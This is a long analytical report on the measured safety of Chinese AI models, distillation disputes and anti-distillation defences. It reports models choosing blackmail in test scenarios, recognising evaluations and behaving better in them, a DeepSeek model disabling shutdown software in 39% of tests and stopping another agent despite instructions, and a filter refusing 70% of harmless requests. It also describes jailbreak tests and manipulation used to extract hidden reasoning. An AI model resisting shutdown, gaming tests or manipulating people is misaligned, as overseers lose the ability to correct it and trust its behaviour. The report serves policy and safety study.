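K3 never leaked information or let anyone die in the tests. On Moonshot's service it was more honest than Claude Sonnet 4.6 and rarely chose blackmail, but without the filter and reasoning it was slightly less honest than GPT-4o. Its attempts to persuade users to undermine human control rose from 7% to 95%. The two set-ups differ in the host, the filter and the use of reasoning, so nobody can tell from these results which change mattered most. Running the unfiltered weights with reasoning on would have helped to separate their effects. Even so, someone who downloads K3 should not rely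 on a test of Moonshot's service.

Refusal rates differed in a similar way. The unfiltered weights refused 86.5% of unsafe requests and only 4% of harmless ones, a good result for an open-weight model. Moonshot's service refused 98% of unsafe requests but also 70% of harmless ones, because its filter returned empty replies to most of them. The audit's appendix lists other refusal figures without reconciling them, so the exact rates are doubtful. Even so, K3, like GLM-5.2, refuses most harmful requests made in a single question but attempts long hacking tasks without objection.

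The Chinese models resisted a standard set of jailbreak prompts better than Claude did. V4 Pro scored 0.03, K3 and GPT-4o scored about 0.05, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.20, where lower scores mean more resistance. The set is public and dates from 2024, so developers have had time to train against it. The result is still evidence against the claim that Chinese models are always easier to jailbreak. V4 Pro had the lowest score here but a 98% blackmail rate, so results on one safety test can be a poor guide to results on another.

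K3 may have behaved well partly because it recognised the test. Agarwal read 100 of K3's reasoning traces from Moonshot's service and found that K3 called the scenario a test in every one, although two AI models used as judges agreed on only 69. K3 named the published experiment behind the scenarios in 42 traces, and in 53 it named Anthropic, whose researchers had devised the experiment. K3 had probably learned of the experiment from published material. A model that recognises a well-known test may behave better in it than with a real customer.

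However, recognising a test does not determine how a model will behave. K3's unfiltered weights recognised the blackmail scenario as a test 91% of the time and still chose blackmail in about a quarter of runs. GPT-4o never mentioned a test but chose blackmail less often. In June, Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models had gone from almost never recognising tests to nearly matching American ones within a few months. One of Chow's examples is V4 Pro, which noted while reasoning that a scenario was probably fictional. It did so in only 1% of Agarwal's runs, which suggests that recognition depends heavily on the scenario.

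Fangcun AI, a Chinese group, has since tested a newer DeepSeek model, V4.1 Flash, in 34 evaluations. The group calls itself independent, and its core members come from Tsinghua University in Beijing. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026), another Reuters report, says that V4.1 Flash did better than earlier V4 models in scenarios involving blackmail and dangerous tools. But when warned that shutdown was imminent, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests. The rate fell to 2% when the model was instructed to allow the shutdown.

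That drop suggests that the model was mostly trying to finish its work, as Fangcun's researchers also concluded, and that a clear instruction usually overrides this. In one long task, though, the model stopped another agent's program to free up memory after being told not to interfere with it. Fangcun warned that V4.1 Flash often seemed to recognise the tests, so its behaviour in ordinary use may differ. Any difference would affect many people, because V4.1 Flash was the most-used model in the week after its release on OpenRouter, a service through which developers reach many companies' models.

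By September 2026, Reuters had found at least 20 studies and evaluations documenting deception, concealed failures or attempts to get around restrictions by agents running on Chinese models. It found no evidence that any of these agents had escaped its operator's control on its own, as agents at American companies had. These studies are therefore weak evidence that Chinese models are worse in this respect. American developers have more capable agents, and an agent has to be quite capable to escape.

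### The testers' interests

CAISI belongs to the US Commerce Department, which also writes the chip controls and wants American AI to outsell Chinese AI. President Trump's AI Action Plan directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese models. When CAISI published its DeepSeek results, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind" and called reliance on foreign AI dangerous. The House Homeland Security Committee now uses the findings on GLM-5.3 to argue for American alternatives.

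These interests are more likely to affect which models CAISI tests and what it emphasises than the numbers it reports. CAISI published results that did not suit its government's case, including GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking and jailbreaks. DeepSeek's own figures for R1 support CAISI's most damaging finding, and Japan's institute found the same growth in GLM-5.3's hacking ability that Z.ai had reported. The British institute, whose government is not a direct party to the distillation dispute, shared responsibility for the Kimi K3 results.

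Anthropic's rates of 64% to 100% deserve more caution because Anthropic sells a competing product, has accused Z.ai of distilling Claude, and chose the techniques for the test. Irregular's finding that GLM-5.3 refused no offensive task is consistent with those rates, but it covers only simulated hacking and does not confirm them.

Other safeguards also make independent checks difficult. OpenAI cancelled Agarwal's access for "prohibitive biological use" after the audit tested GPT-4o on hazardous-knowledge questions. In the same audit, a filter blocked 757 of the 1,273 biology questions sent to Claude Sonnet 4.6, so the model's score on those questions reflects the filter more than the model. Outside testers can examine a downloaded Chinese model as closely as they like, but they need the makers' help to test the closed American models in the comparison without filters.

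A model's trained limits can depend strongly on the language of the question. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points when asked in Chinese, but only 7% in English and fewer still in Spanish and Arabic. This finding concerns political censorship, not refusal to help with weapons, but a model that refuses well in English may need a separate test in every other language its users speak.

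## Possible causes of the measured safety gap

Anthropic attributes weak safeguards in Chinese models to distillation, which it says copies a teacher model's skills but not its refusals. Laboratory experiments show that this can happen, but not that it happened at DeepSeek or Moonshot. Safeguards could also be weak because a company spent little on safety training, its government worries more about other dangers, or it had too few chips and staff. Several of these causes may operate together, but each would produce a different pattern.

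| Main cause | What should follow |
|---|---|
| Distillation | Companies that distil more have less guarded models |
| Little investment in safety training | Companies with similar chips and teachers differ, and a company's models improve when it tries harder |
| National priorities | The same model is strict on subjects its government regulates and lax on others |
| Shortage of chips and staff | Developers with plenty of both do better, and the costliest safety work suffers most |

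### Comparing companies

A comparison of MiniMax and DeepSeek is weak evidence against distillation as the main cause. In February 2026, Anthropic attributed more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to MiniMax and only about 150,000 to DeepSeek. If distillation were the main cause, MiniMax should have one of the least guarded Chinese models. Yet MiniMax did almost as well as Claude in the pilot test of requests for help with terrorism, while DeepSeek's 2025 models complied with almost every jailbroken request. The evidence is weak because these were different tests, nobody outside MiniMax knows which of its models learned from Claude, and DeepSeek may also have distilled OpenAI's models earlier.

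Anthropic and the US agencies also accuse Z.ai, whose GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking better than the other Chinese models CAISI tested. Axios reported that researchers at the software company Graphistry suggested GLM-5.2 was an "illegal distillation" of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Z.ai did not reply to Axios. If the researchers are right, a heavily distilled model can still have fairly good safeguards.

But it is unclear how much distillation went into GLM-5.2. Anthropic's only count of the answers Z.ai collected covers 17 days in June and July 2026. Z.ai released the model on 16 June, so most of those answers probably came too late to shape it. GLM-5.2 still shows that a company accused of distillation can produce a relatively well-guarded model.

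GLM-5.2's safeguards are also good only by comparison. The model refused none of the offensive hacking tasks, or the biology tasks with both harmless and harmful uses, that the safety nonprofit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test. GLM-5.2's compliance fits CAISI's finding that it builds exploits when nobody states a malicious purpose.

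Publishing a model's weights doesn't by itself make it comply with jailbroken requests. CAISI tested OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss alongside DeepSeek's models in 2025, and the American models together complied with 8% of jailbroken requests, compared with 94% for DeepSeek's most secure model. If the 8% is a simple average of all four American models, gpt-oss complied with at most 32%, even if the other three refused everything. Open release explains why a downloaded model has no filter or monitoring, but not why DeepSeek's models complied so often. OpenAI and DeepSeek differ in money, chips, staff and national rules, and the comparison can't show which of those mattered.

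### Successive models from one company

Comparing two models from the same developer holds constant the country and most of the staff and chips. DeepSeek trained R1 from the same base model as V3. With the filter off, R1 gave unsafe answers to 86% of jailbroken questions and V3 to 36%. The cause must lie in what DeepSeek did after pretraining, chiefly the training in step-by-step reasoning. Distillation remains a possible cause, since OpenAI says DeepSeek collected answers from OpenAI's models. But reinforcement learning can also make a model less safe, as it seemed to do in Kini and colleagues' comparison of reasoning models.

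Repairing such damage takes little data. China Unicom's researchers got DeepSeek's distilled models to refuse more often by using about 50,000 examples, a sixteenth of the number DeepSeek used to make the models. A company that leaves the damage in place either has not looked for it or has not made fixing it a priority.

*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Z.ai developed GLM-5.3 from GLM-5.2 by adding training tasks that rewarded the model for finding security flaws. The model's score for exploiting flaws also rose, from 24% to 54%, which Z.ai had not intended. Anthropic later got past GLM-5.3's safeguards at least 64% of the time. Nobody has published the same test on GLM-5.2, so it is unclear whether the safeguards became weaker or failed to keep up with the model's abilities. Anthropic also says Z.ai collected another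 American model's answers to hacking problems. If so, both distillation and Z.ai's own goals changed between the two versions.

More recent changes suggest that Chinese developers can make their models safer when they choose to. *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter from the Beijing social enterprise Concordia AI, reported in October 2026 that Moonshot had curbed the use of Kimi for offensive hacking. It also described how DeepSeek reduces reward hacking in agents.

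Together, these comparisons point more to low investment in safety training than to distillation as a cause of the gap. The evidence for low investment is indirect because it comes from the finished models. None of these companies publishes its safety spending or staffing.

### What the developers publish, promise and allow

The *AI Safety Index* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, graded nine developers on evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. Seven outside experts, one of them from a Beijing university, gave the grades. In the table from the index, the overall score runs from 0 to 4.3, and "Current harms" includes results on safety tests along with privacy, watermarking and military use.

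| Developer | Overall score | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | C | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D- | C- |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | F | C- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | F | C- | D- |
| xAI | 0.65 | D- | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D- | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F |

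The three Chinese companies all failed on risk assessment, which covers tests for dangerous abilities and access for outside testers. None had published a safety framework, a document saying which dangers a developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. But Z.ai and Alibaba did better on current harms than the American companies Meta and xAI, and the French company Mistral came last overall. Companies can therefore have poor safety practices without being subject to Chinese rules or short of chips. The grades partly depend on openness, so a company that does good safety work in private will score badly.

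Alibaba disclosed more about its models' tendency to misbehave than the other Chinese developers did. It divides safety work between the team that trains its Qwen models and a company-wide security team. Z.ai was the only one of the three Chinese developers to answer the institute's survey, though xAI and Mistral did not answer it either, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports. The institute did not grade Moonshot.

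*Test, Standardize, Restrict*, a Just Security opinion piece by a former American diplomat for AI, overgeneralizes when it argues that Chinese developers neither test their models rigorously nor publish much about them. DeepSeek's report on R1 included results with the filter off that made the model look very unsafe. The criticism fits Z.ai better. CAISI notes that Z.ai published GLM-5.2's programming results but none for hacking ability, agent hijacking or safeguards. For GLM-5.3, Z.ai let vetted security partners examine the model during the two weeks before it released the weights. It also published hacking scores, which indicate how dangerous the model might be but not how often it refuses harmful requests.

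Anyone can test open weights without the developer's permission, but outside testers usually get the weights only when the public does. UK AISI and CAISI published their results for Kimi K3 a few days before its weights came out, but they could run only a selection of hacking tests because of how the model was hosted at the time.

Chinese developers have also signed several voluntary commitments. Zhipu, now Z.ai, joined the Frontier AI Safety Commitments that Britain and South Korea announced at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes these as an attempt to get developers to agree on best practices. Signatories promised to publish a safety framework, but Z.ai had not done so two years later. In China, 17 companies made commitments through the country's AI Industry Alliance, according to China Daily. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that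 DeepSeek signed at first but was missing from the second round in July 2025. It also reports that no Chinese signatory had fulfilled the Seoul commitments by then and compliance elsewhere was patchy. Thirteen Chinese companies later signed commitments on the safety of AI agents, according to *AI Safety in China #26*.

American companies have broken promises too. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause if their models became too dangerous. Its reviewers criticized the Chinese companies specifically for leaving safety strategy to the government, which one reviewer called "complete passivity". If the reviewers are right, the limits on these companies' models will depend heavily on what Chinese rules cover.

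### What Chinese rules require

*AI Policy in China* (Ng, 2024) describes the country's policy as layers that range from binding regulations to voluntary measures. The main binding text is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023. Article 4 requires generated content to uphold "core socialist values". It bans, among other things, content that incites subversion or separatism, promotes terrorism, or spreads false and harmful information. A company whose service could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities.

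In 2024 TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, turned these duties into a test that later became the basis for a national standard. The 2024 version lists 31 risks. A model must refuse at least 95% of a set of questions that it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a set that it should answer. The questions to refuse cover politically and socially forbidden content and discrimination, much the same subjects that China Unicom tested DeepSeek's distilled models on. TC260 also tells companies to watch for the use of AI to write malware or make biological and chemical weapons, but it sets no pass mark for those dangers.

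The Interim Measures apply to services offered to the public in China, not to models that a company only develops or uses internally, so a developer can meet much of its legal duty with a filter on its own website. DeepSeek and Moonshot both run such filters. The rules therefore encourage a kind of safeguard that is not included when someone downloads the weights.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, published in September 2026, covers far more topics. It attributes unreliable safeguards partly to insufficient safety training. It also warns that users of open models can remove the safeguards and that developers cannot update every copy. It describes models that disabled shutdown scripts, hid their abilities from testers, or broke out of a test into real systems. It adds that poor synthetic data (synthetic data is training material generated by a model or program) can make a model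 lose rare information and amplify existing biases. Distilled answers are one kind of synthetic data, and refusals are usually rare among them.

The framework is not mandatory, though regulators may use it as a benchmark, according to the law professor Wen Yuheng in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). China's internet regulator has been slow to add binding law. It had relied on annual updates to the framework since issuing its generative AI rules, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* (2025). *AI Safety in China #23* reports that a revision of the Cybersecurity Law added a clause on AI but no new duties for developers.

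Official attention to severe risks has grown since. Sheehan and Singer's *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (2025) found that the previous version of the framework still focused on "information content risks" but had added weapons and the abuse of open models. *AI Safety in China #24* reports that in November 2025 a think tank under China's industry ministry ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority and found that most coding models it tested lacked safeguards against misuse for hacking. In July 2026, President Xi Jinping spoke publicly of AI escaping human control, apparently for the first time. DigiChina's *Forum*, a Stanford discussion of the speech, includes doubts that China's leaders share foreign researchers' concerns about models that pursue the wrong goals. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) nevertheless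 reports that Chinese policymakers have been preparing for some of the dangers that worry researchers at Anthropic.

The best evidence that national priorities matter comes from comparing how one model handles different subjects. Just Security's article says that downloaded Chinese models still deny the Tiananmen Square massacre, and that a DeepSeek model refused none of CAISI's requests for help with hacking or online fraud. Both results come from the same chips, staff and teacher models. Claude's ordinary answers would not teach a student model to deny the massacre, so a developer that distils Claude must add this behaviour itself. It could have trained the model just as firmly to refuse to help with scams.

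Political limits may be easier to train than limits on hacking help, because questions about Tiananmen form a narrow subject, while hacking requests overlap with legitimate security work. Priorities also don't explain everything, since GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 refuse most openly malicious requests even though no Chinese rule sets a pass mark for refusing them. In its early 2026 monitoring, Concordia AI found that safeguards against misuse were improving across leading models, while safety against loss of control had stagnated.

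### Whether a shortage of chips leaves less for safety

Critics of export controls can argue that scarcity pushes companies towards copying and leaves them less computing power for safety. Even a modest shortage could badly hurt safety work. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a developer has 100 units of computing power and needs 90 to keep up with its rivals. A 5% cut in its supply would halve what remains for everything else, including safety tests. Distillation, however, reduces the computing power needed to keep up. A company that saves 20 units by copying could use them for safety or for a more capable model.

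China does have an overall shortage of chips. Four American technology companies invested at least $350 billion in 2025, while China's main cloud providers invested less than $40 billion, according to estimates cited by Luong, though another estimate for China reached $98 billion. xAI used about 33 times as much computing to train Grok 4 as Alibaba used to train its largest model that year. Yet xAI received a lower safety score than Alibaba, so having plenty of chips is not enough to make a company careful.

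Z.ai's case supports the same conclusion. In January 2025, the United States added the company to the Entity List, which restricts exports to named organisations. Z.ai had no obvious advantage in chips over DeepSeek or Moonshot, but its GLM-5.2 had better safeguards than their models in CAISI's tests. Z.ai also seems able to afford safety work. According to CAISI, its revenue was only $105 million in 2025, but its market value reached $65 billion by July 2026, which gives it ways to raise money.

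Teaching a model basic refusals takes little compute, because a few tens of thousands of examples are a tiny part of a large model's training. O'Brien and colleagues also filtered dangerous biology out of pretraining text using less than 1% of the training compute. Other protections take much more. Lee and colleagues needed 60% to 80% as much compute to remove knowledge from a finished model as to train a new one, and searching for new attacks on an agent requires running it repeatedly on long tasks. A chip shortage could therefore plausibly explain limited testing, but it is a poor explanation for missing refusals. Nobody has published a measurement of how the shortage affects safety work at any Chinese company.

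Supporters of controls reply that distillation also needs chips, so restricting chips limits copying. Just Security's article calls for both stronger controls and action against distillation, to slow Chinese developers down. This would make their future models less capable than they would otherwise be, which offers some protection against misuse, but it would give nobody a reason to train better refusals.

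The evidence so far doesn't show whether export controls increase or reduce distillation. The largest campaigns that Anthropic has described took place in 2026, more than three years after the first controls. The controls therefore did not prevent distillation, but the timing doesn't show that they caused it. American researchers, who faced no export controls, distilled OpenAI's models to make Alpaca and Vicuna because copying was cheaper than collecting answers from people. TC260 counts export controls themselves as a safety risk that could cut off supplies of chips, software and services.

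### An experiment that would separate the causes

The effect of distillation is the easiest to isolate. Researchers could take one large open-weight base model and train four versions of it, all on the same coding and reasoning prompts:

| | No safety training afterwards | The same safety training afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Answers from people or from the model itself | A | B |
| Answers from a well-guarded teacher | C | D |

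If C complied with many more harmful requests than A, training on the teacher's answers would be doing more damage than ordinary training. If B and D were then equally safe, a developer could undo that damage with modest effort, and a company that released a model like C would have chosen to release it that way. If D stayed much less safe than B, distillation would be causing damage that is hard to undo, and Anthropic's explanation would look much stronger.

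Budathoki and colleagues made a comparison like the one between A and C, but used models with two or three billion weights. A convincing version would need a model close to the frontier, several training runs of each kind, and versions with similar programming ability, so that a difference in skill wouldn't be mistaken for a difference in safety. It would test refusals, jailbreaks and hijacking with all filters off. The teacher could be gpt-oss, whose weights anyone can use. Repeating the safety training with 1%, 5% and 20% of the original computing budget would also show how much safety a developer short of chips has to give up.

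Changes in export policy offer a rough substitute for an experiment, since researchers cannot randomly assign companies to countries or ration their chips. The November 2026 rule on rented computing power will affect companies that train in foreign data centres more than those that train at home. If chip shortages hold back safety work, companies that rent abroad should publish fewer safety tests and release models with weaker safeguards than they did before the rule, relative to any change at companies that train at home.

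## Measures against distillation and their side effects

American companies and officials have tried several ways to stop distillation or make it less rewarding. The measures all aim to limit the student model's abilities, and none of them trains it to refuse harmful requests. They can therefore improve safety only by making Chinese models weaker or delaying them, and some carry risks of their own.

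### Detecting and banning accounts

To detect distillers, the NSA, CISA and FBI advise developers to watch for new accounts that immediately run at their usage limit, cheap subscriptions with very heavy use, and accounts that send requests at the rate of a large business. The agencies also want AI companies, cloud providers and resellers to compare what they see. Distillers spread their requests over many providers, so a campaign may look unremarkable to each one.

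Distillers have prepared for bans with software that switches to another route when a company blocks one, according to the agencies. During the campaigns that Anthropic described in February 2026, new accounts replaced banned ones within hours. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation with unrelated requests to hide the pattern, according to Just Security. Anthropic has since become faster at banning accounts. It has banned tens of thousands, some less than two hours after they began an attack, according to 许's *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, an article on a Chinese financial news site.

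When one company makes its models harder to distill, developers can switch to another company's. Moonshot has begun distilling Google's and Meta's models because OpenAI and Anthropic made theirs harder to copy, according to a Reuters report cited in Constantin (2026), *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*. A person familiar with Moonshot said that Google's and Meta's latest releases made them attractive substitutes.

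Nothing suggests that Moonshot chose these models for their weak safeguards, but any distiller facing a ban could choose models that way. Z.ai did so when Claude Fable 5 would not supply hacking skills. The change of teacher probably matters less for the student's refusals, since safer teachers did not reliably produce safer students in Pathmanathan and Huang's experiments.

Bans also affect people who are not distilling. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so a Chinese safety researcher who wants to compare Claude with a local model may have to use the same resellers as Alibaba.

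### Hiding the reasoning

Anthropic has measured how much its hidden reasoning traces help a distiller. 许 reports that a student model trained on the full traces of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, while one trained on summaries scored 71.8%. Hiding the traces therefore made the student clearly weaker, but it was still capable. Without the student's score before training, these figures don't show how much it learned from the summaries.

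Moonshot and DeepSeek recovered hidden reasoning traces by copying a code from one conversation into another. With Anthropic's newer models, accounts created after 31 August 2026 cannot edit the earlier part of a conversation, and older models cannot read a newer model's reasoning. A two-stage classifier also blocks attempts to extract the reasoning, such as requests to translate it into another language. Customers who keep trying face tighter limits, and since 24 September Anthropic has charged for the requests it blocks.

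Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gives early evidence that these methods cut the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%. The figure refers to reasoning tokens, according to a Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle, *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026). It presumably excludes extraction that Anthropic did not detect.

Even a 99% cut in exchanges may leave a lot of training data. If Alibaba's 151 million exchanges fell by 90% to 99%, about 1.5 million to 15 million would remain. DeepSeek made its six small distilled models with about 800,000 examples, though collecting one useful example can take several exchanges.

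OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes operators who began extracting its models' hidden reasoning in early July 2026. OpenAI linked them to Moonshot. They manipulated the models into reproducing the reasoning, without breaking any encryption or reaching stored conversations. How well hiding the reasoning works as a defence therefore depends on how well the model resists manipulation.

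The measures also affect ordinary customers. Anthropic puts the classifier's false alarm rate below 0.1%, which could mean up to 10,000 wrongly blocked requests per ten million legitimate ones, and Anthropic charges for the blocked requests too. Some developers had to rewrite software that relied on editing conversations. Anthropic also gave up what it calls meaningful revenue on trillions of tokens. It acknowledges that distillers are paying customers, which gives AI companies a commercial reason to do nothing.

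Reasoning traces are also evidence about how a model behaves. Agarwal read Kimi K3's traces and found that the model had recognised a blackmail scenario as a test. An outside tester who sees only a summary could miss this, though the developer can still read the originals and could show them to testers it trusts. A student model also can't learn a teacher's reasons for refusing from hidden traces, which removes one way of copying caution. The companies that distilled Claude showed no interest in those reasons, so this is a small loss for now.

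### Changing answers so that they teach less

A company that wants customers to see its model's reasoning can instead use antidistillation, which means altering the reasoning traces so that people can still use them but a student model learns little from them. An early method, Antidistillation Sampling (ADS), steers the teacher model towards words that would teach a small stand-in student badly. The resulting traces are often visibly broken. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Hartman, Choraria and colleagues, 2026) found that on average about 59% of an ADS trace had no meaningful content, which makes such traces easy to filter out.

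Hartman and colleagues describe the contest between the two sides as a game. The AI company picks a set of altered traces D, and the distiller replies with the best available training method A. The company wants:

max over D in B of [ min over A of the average of L(A(D), x) ]

L is the trained student's error on a question x. B is the set of alterations the company may make, which Hartman and colleagues restrict to changes that are hard to detect. Without that restriction, the company could raise the student's error by publishing nonsense, which would be useless to customers and obvious to the distiller.

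The paper's own method, TARS, deletes sentences from the model's reasoning. It measures how strongly the model attends to each sentence while writing later ones. A few sentences, called thought anchors, have far more influence than the rest. TARS then removes up to a chosen number of sentences, starting with expressions of doubt, such as "Wait, I made a mistake", followed by plans and self-checks. Within each type, it ranks sentences by influence. It keeps the problem statement and the final answer. The editing happens after the model has finished, so it doesn't change the answer's accuracy.

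The students had between one and three billion weights and generally scored lower as TARS deleted more sentences. Deleting the anchors did more damage than deleting sentences at random. Hartman and colleagues also tried asking the teacher each question four times and keeping the longest reply, a simple countermeasure that largely failed against TARS but helped students trained on ADS traces.

TARS makes the explanations customers receive worse. Another AI model rated the traces for coherence, fluency and completeness. On competition mathematics, the average rating fell from 4.62 to 4.05 when TARS could delete ten sentences, and to 2.56 when it could delete 30. On easier school problems, the same limits lowered it from 4.89 to 3.12 and 1.06. With ten deletions on the competition problems, TARS also raised perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable the text is to another model, by about 45%.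 ADS raised it by no more than 7%. A distiller who checks perplexity might therefore notice TARS more easily.

TARS could also reduce safety in ways the experiments did not measure. It first removes sentences that express self-doubt or lay out a plan, so customers would see reasoning that looks more confident than it was. A student model trained on this reasoning might learn to proceed without checking its work, which would be risky in an agent that can delete files. Hartman and colleagues tested the students only on mathematics and general knowledge, so we don't know whether they became more reckless.

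Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation*, change the words as the teacher writes them. Their method, CALA, leaves the teacher's weights alone and trains a small add-on called an adapter. A model's probabilities for the next token come from raw scores, which the softmax function converts. The adapter adds a correction to the scores:

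q = softmax(z + δ · A(h))

Here z stands for the original scores, h for the teacher's internal state and A(h) for the correction. The company can set the strength δ anywhere from 0 to 1, where 0 leaves the teacher unchanged.

To train the adapter, Dao and colleagues take a small stand-in student and nudge its weights in the direction that makes it worse at predicting the teacher's text. They then train the adapter to move the teacher's probabilities towards those of the worsened student. They do this only among the words that student considers likely, and mostly at points where it is unsure. A second goal keeps the teacher close to its normal behaviour so that the text stays fluent. The two goals can pull against each other, so each training step combines them:

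g = g₁ + λ · g₂, where λ = max(0, κ − (g₁ · g₂) / |g₂|²)

The direction g₁ keeps the teacher useful, and g₂ makes its text harder to learn from. If the two already point in similar directions, λ is small or zero. If they conflict, λ grows until the step contains a minimum amount of g₂, which κ sets. Without this minimum, keeping the text fluent could cancel the protection.

The teacher was a seven-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, and the student was a three-billion-parameter Llama. The table shows their accuracy on school mathematics problems at four settings. For the last column, the distiller first discarded the 20% of traces that the untrained student predicted least well.

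| Setting | Teacher (%) | Student (%) | Student after filtering (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mildest | 89.7 | 55.5 | 56.4 |
| Second | 83.5 | 50.8 | 54.0 |
| Third | 79.2 | 47.3 | 51.8 |
| Strongest | 65.1 | 34.2 | 44.6 |

Between the mildest and strongest settings, the teacher lost 25 points of accuracy and the student lost 21, or only 12 once the distiller filtered the traces. An ordinary customer would therefore lose more accuracy than the distiller. The company would do better to use the mildest setting or to apply the stronger ones only to users it suspects of distillation.

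CALA still improves on ADS in some ways. At similar teacher accuracy, it protected better before filtering, with students scoring three to six points lower than under ADS, but ADS protected better after filtering at the two stronger settings. CALA took 22% longer than the unprotected teacher to produce a batch of answers, while ADS took about three and a half times as long. In a blind check of 50 traces from each method, 14 of CALA's and 19 of ADS's failed a strict test of valid reasoning, a difference that could easily be chance. The check included no unprotected traces, so it doesn't show how many of those errors the defences caused.

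Dao and colleagues did not test what happens when a distiller has another model rewrite the traces before training on them. This is an obvious next step for distillers, since Z.ai has already used Claude to clean reasoning traces.

### Secret alterations and the Farewell affair

In the September advisory, US security agencies ask American companies to "subtly alter responses" when they suspect malicious distillation, to make the answers less useful for it. According to *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers* (Hsiao, 2026), the advice applies to requests that a company has identified with high confidence, and the company would not tell the user. Targeting these requests avoids degrading every customer's answers, but the secrecy makes mistakes harder to correct. A customer whose account is closed by mistake can complain, while one who receives subtly worse answers may never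 find out and may build them into a product.

Resellers make such mistakes more likely to hurt someone. Moonshot relayed its customers' requests through accounts with Anthropic. If Anthropic had altered its replies to those accounts, people who thought they were using Kimi would have received the altered answers.

The United States has secretly supplied a rival with flawed technology before. In 1981, France told the Reagan administration about Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB officer code-named Farewell, who had given French intelligence thousands of documents. They showed which Western technology the Soviet Union was trying to collect. Gus Weiss, a White House official at the time, later wrote in *The Farewell Dossier*, a 1996 article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, that he had proposed giving Soviet collectors versions of the products they wanted that would seem genuine on arrival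 and fail later. According to Weiss, the CIA, the FBI and the Pentagon carried out the plan with help from American industry.

According to Weiss, altered chips ended up in Soviet military equipment, flawed turbines on a gas pipeline, and faulty plans in chemical plants and a tractor factory. Weiss believed the scheme would work even if the KGB discovered it, because Soviet officials would then distrust everything they had collected.

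Many retellings add the disputed claim that sabotaged American software blew up a Siberian gas pipeline in 1982. The claim comes from *At the Abyss* (2004), a memoir by Thomas Reed, a former Air Force secretary. Weiss mentions turbines but no explosion, a retired KGB officer who had served in the region denied Reed's version, and the political scientist Thomas Rid found no reports from the time confirming it. Even the more modest claims need some caution, because Weiss was describing the success of a plan he had proposed.

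Weiss's argument about distrust partly applies to AI. The advisory is public, so every distiller now has a reason to doubt the answers it collects and to spend money checking them. The agencies say that Chinese companies already have elaborate systems for spotting such countermeasures. A distiller can run a program that a model wrote to see whether it works, or ask two American models the same question and compare their answers. The flaws these checks miss would be subtle, such as a security hole in a program that otherwise works.

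Such flaws could also make a student model behave badly outside programming. For *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming answers with undisclosed security holes. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions unrelated to programming. The effect disappeared when the training requests asked for insecure code for a lesson on security, which suggests that the concealment mattered. A company that secretly put flaws in its answers would produce similar training data. The distiller would probably mix it with a lot of sound data, which might weaken the effect, but nobody has tested this on a distilled frontier model.

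Chinese open-weight models are available to anyone, so they can spread more widely than the Farewell products, which went to a few Soviet factories and weapons programmes. In *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, an article in the state-run Global Times, Chen and Li (2026) cite OpenRouter data showing Chinese models ahead of American ones in weekly use for 19 weeks in a row. American companies also build on these models, as Cursor did with Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. If an American company planted faults in Moonshot's training data, those faults could therefore end up in software that Americans use.

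Faulty data could also reach the Chinese military, which has bought many systems that use DeepSeek's models. Some officials might welcome that, as the CIA welcomed the failure of Soviet equipment, but a model that misreads intelligence can make a war more likely as well as harder for China to win. If a system mistook an exercise for an attack, the United States would be among those in danger. The sabotage would also be hard to target, because the company that altered the answers could not know which models or military systems they ended up in.

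Making an answer less instructive is much less risky than making it wrong. TARS, for instance, never changes the final answer. The advisory calls for altered responses to reduce the distiller's reward, which a company can do by giving a short but correct answer. Refusing the request or closing the account is safer still, because neither puts errors into anyone's training data.

### Delays at Z.ai and Moonshot

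Reuters reported on 26 November 2026 that the defences had begun to slow Chinese developers. Z.ai missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, a model with roughly three trillion weights. The Business Times cited one person familiar with the matter as saying that more effective safeguards against distillation were part of the reason. The new US rule on renting computing power abroad, which had taken effect a week earlier, could cause further delay.

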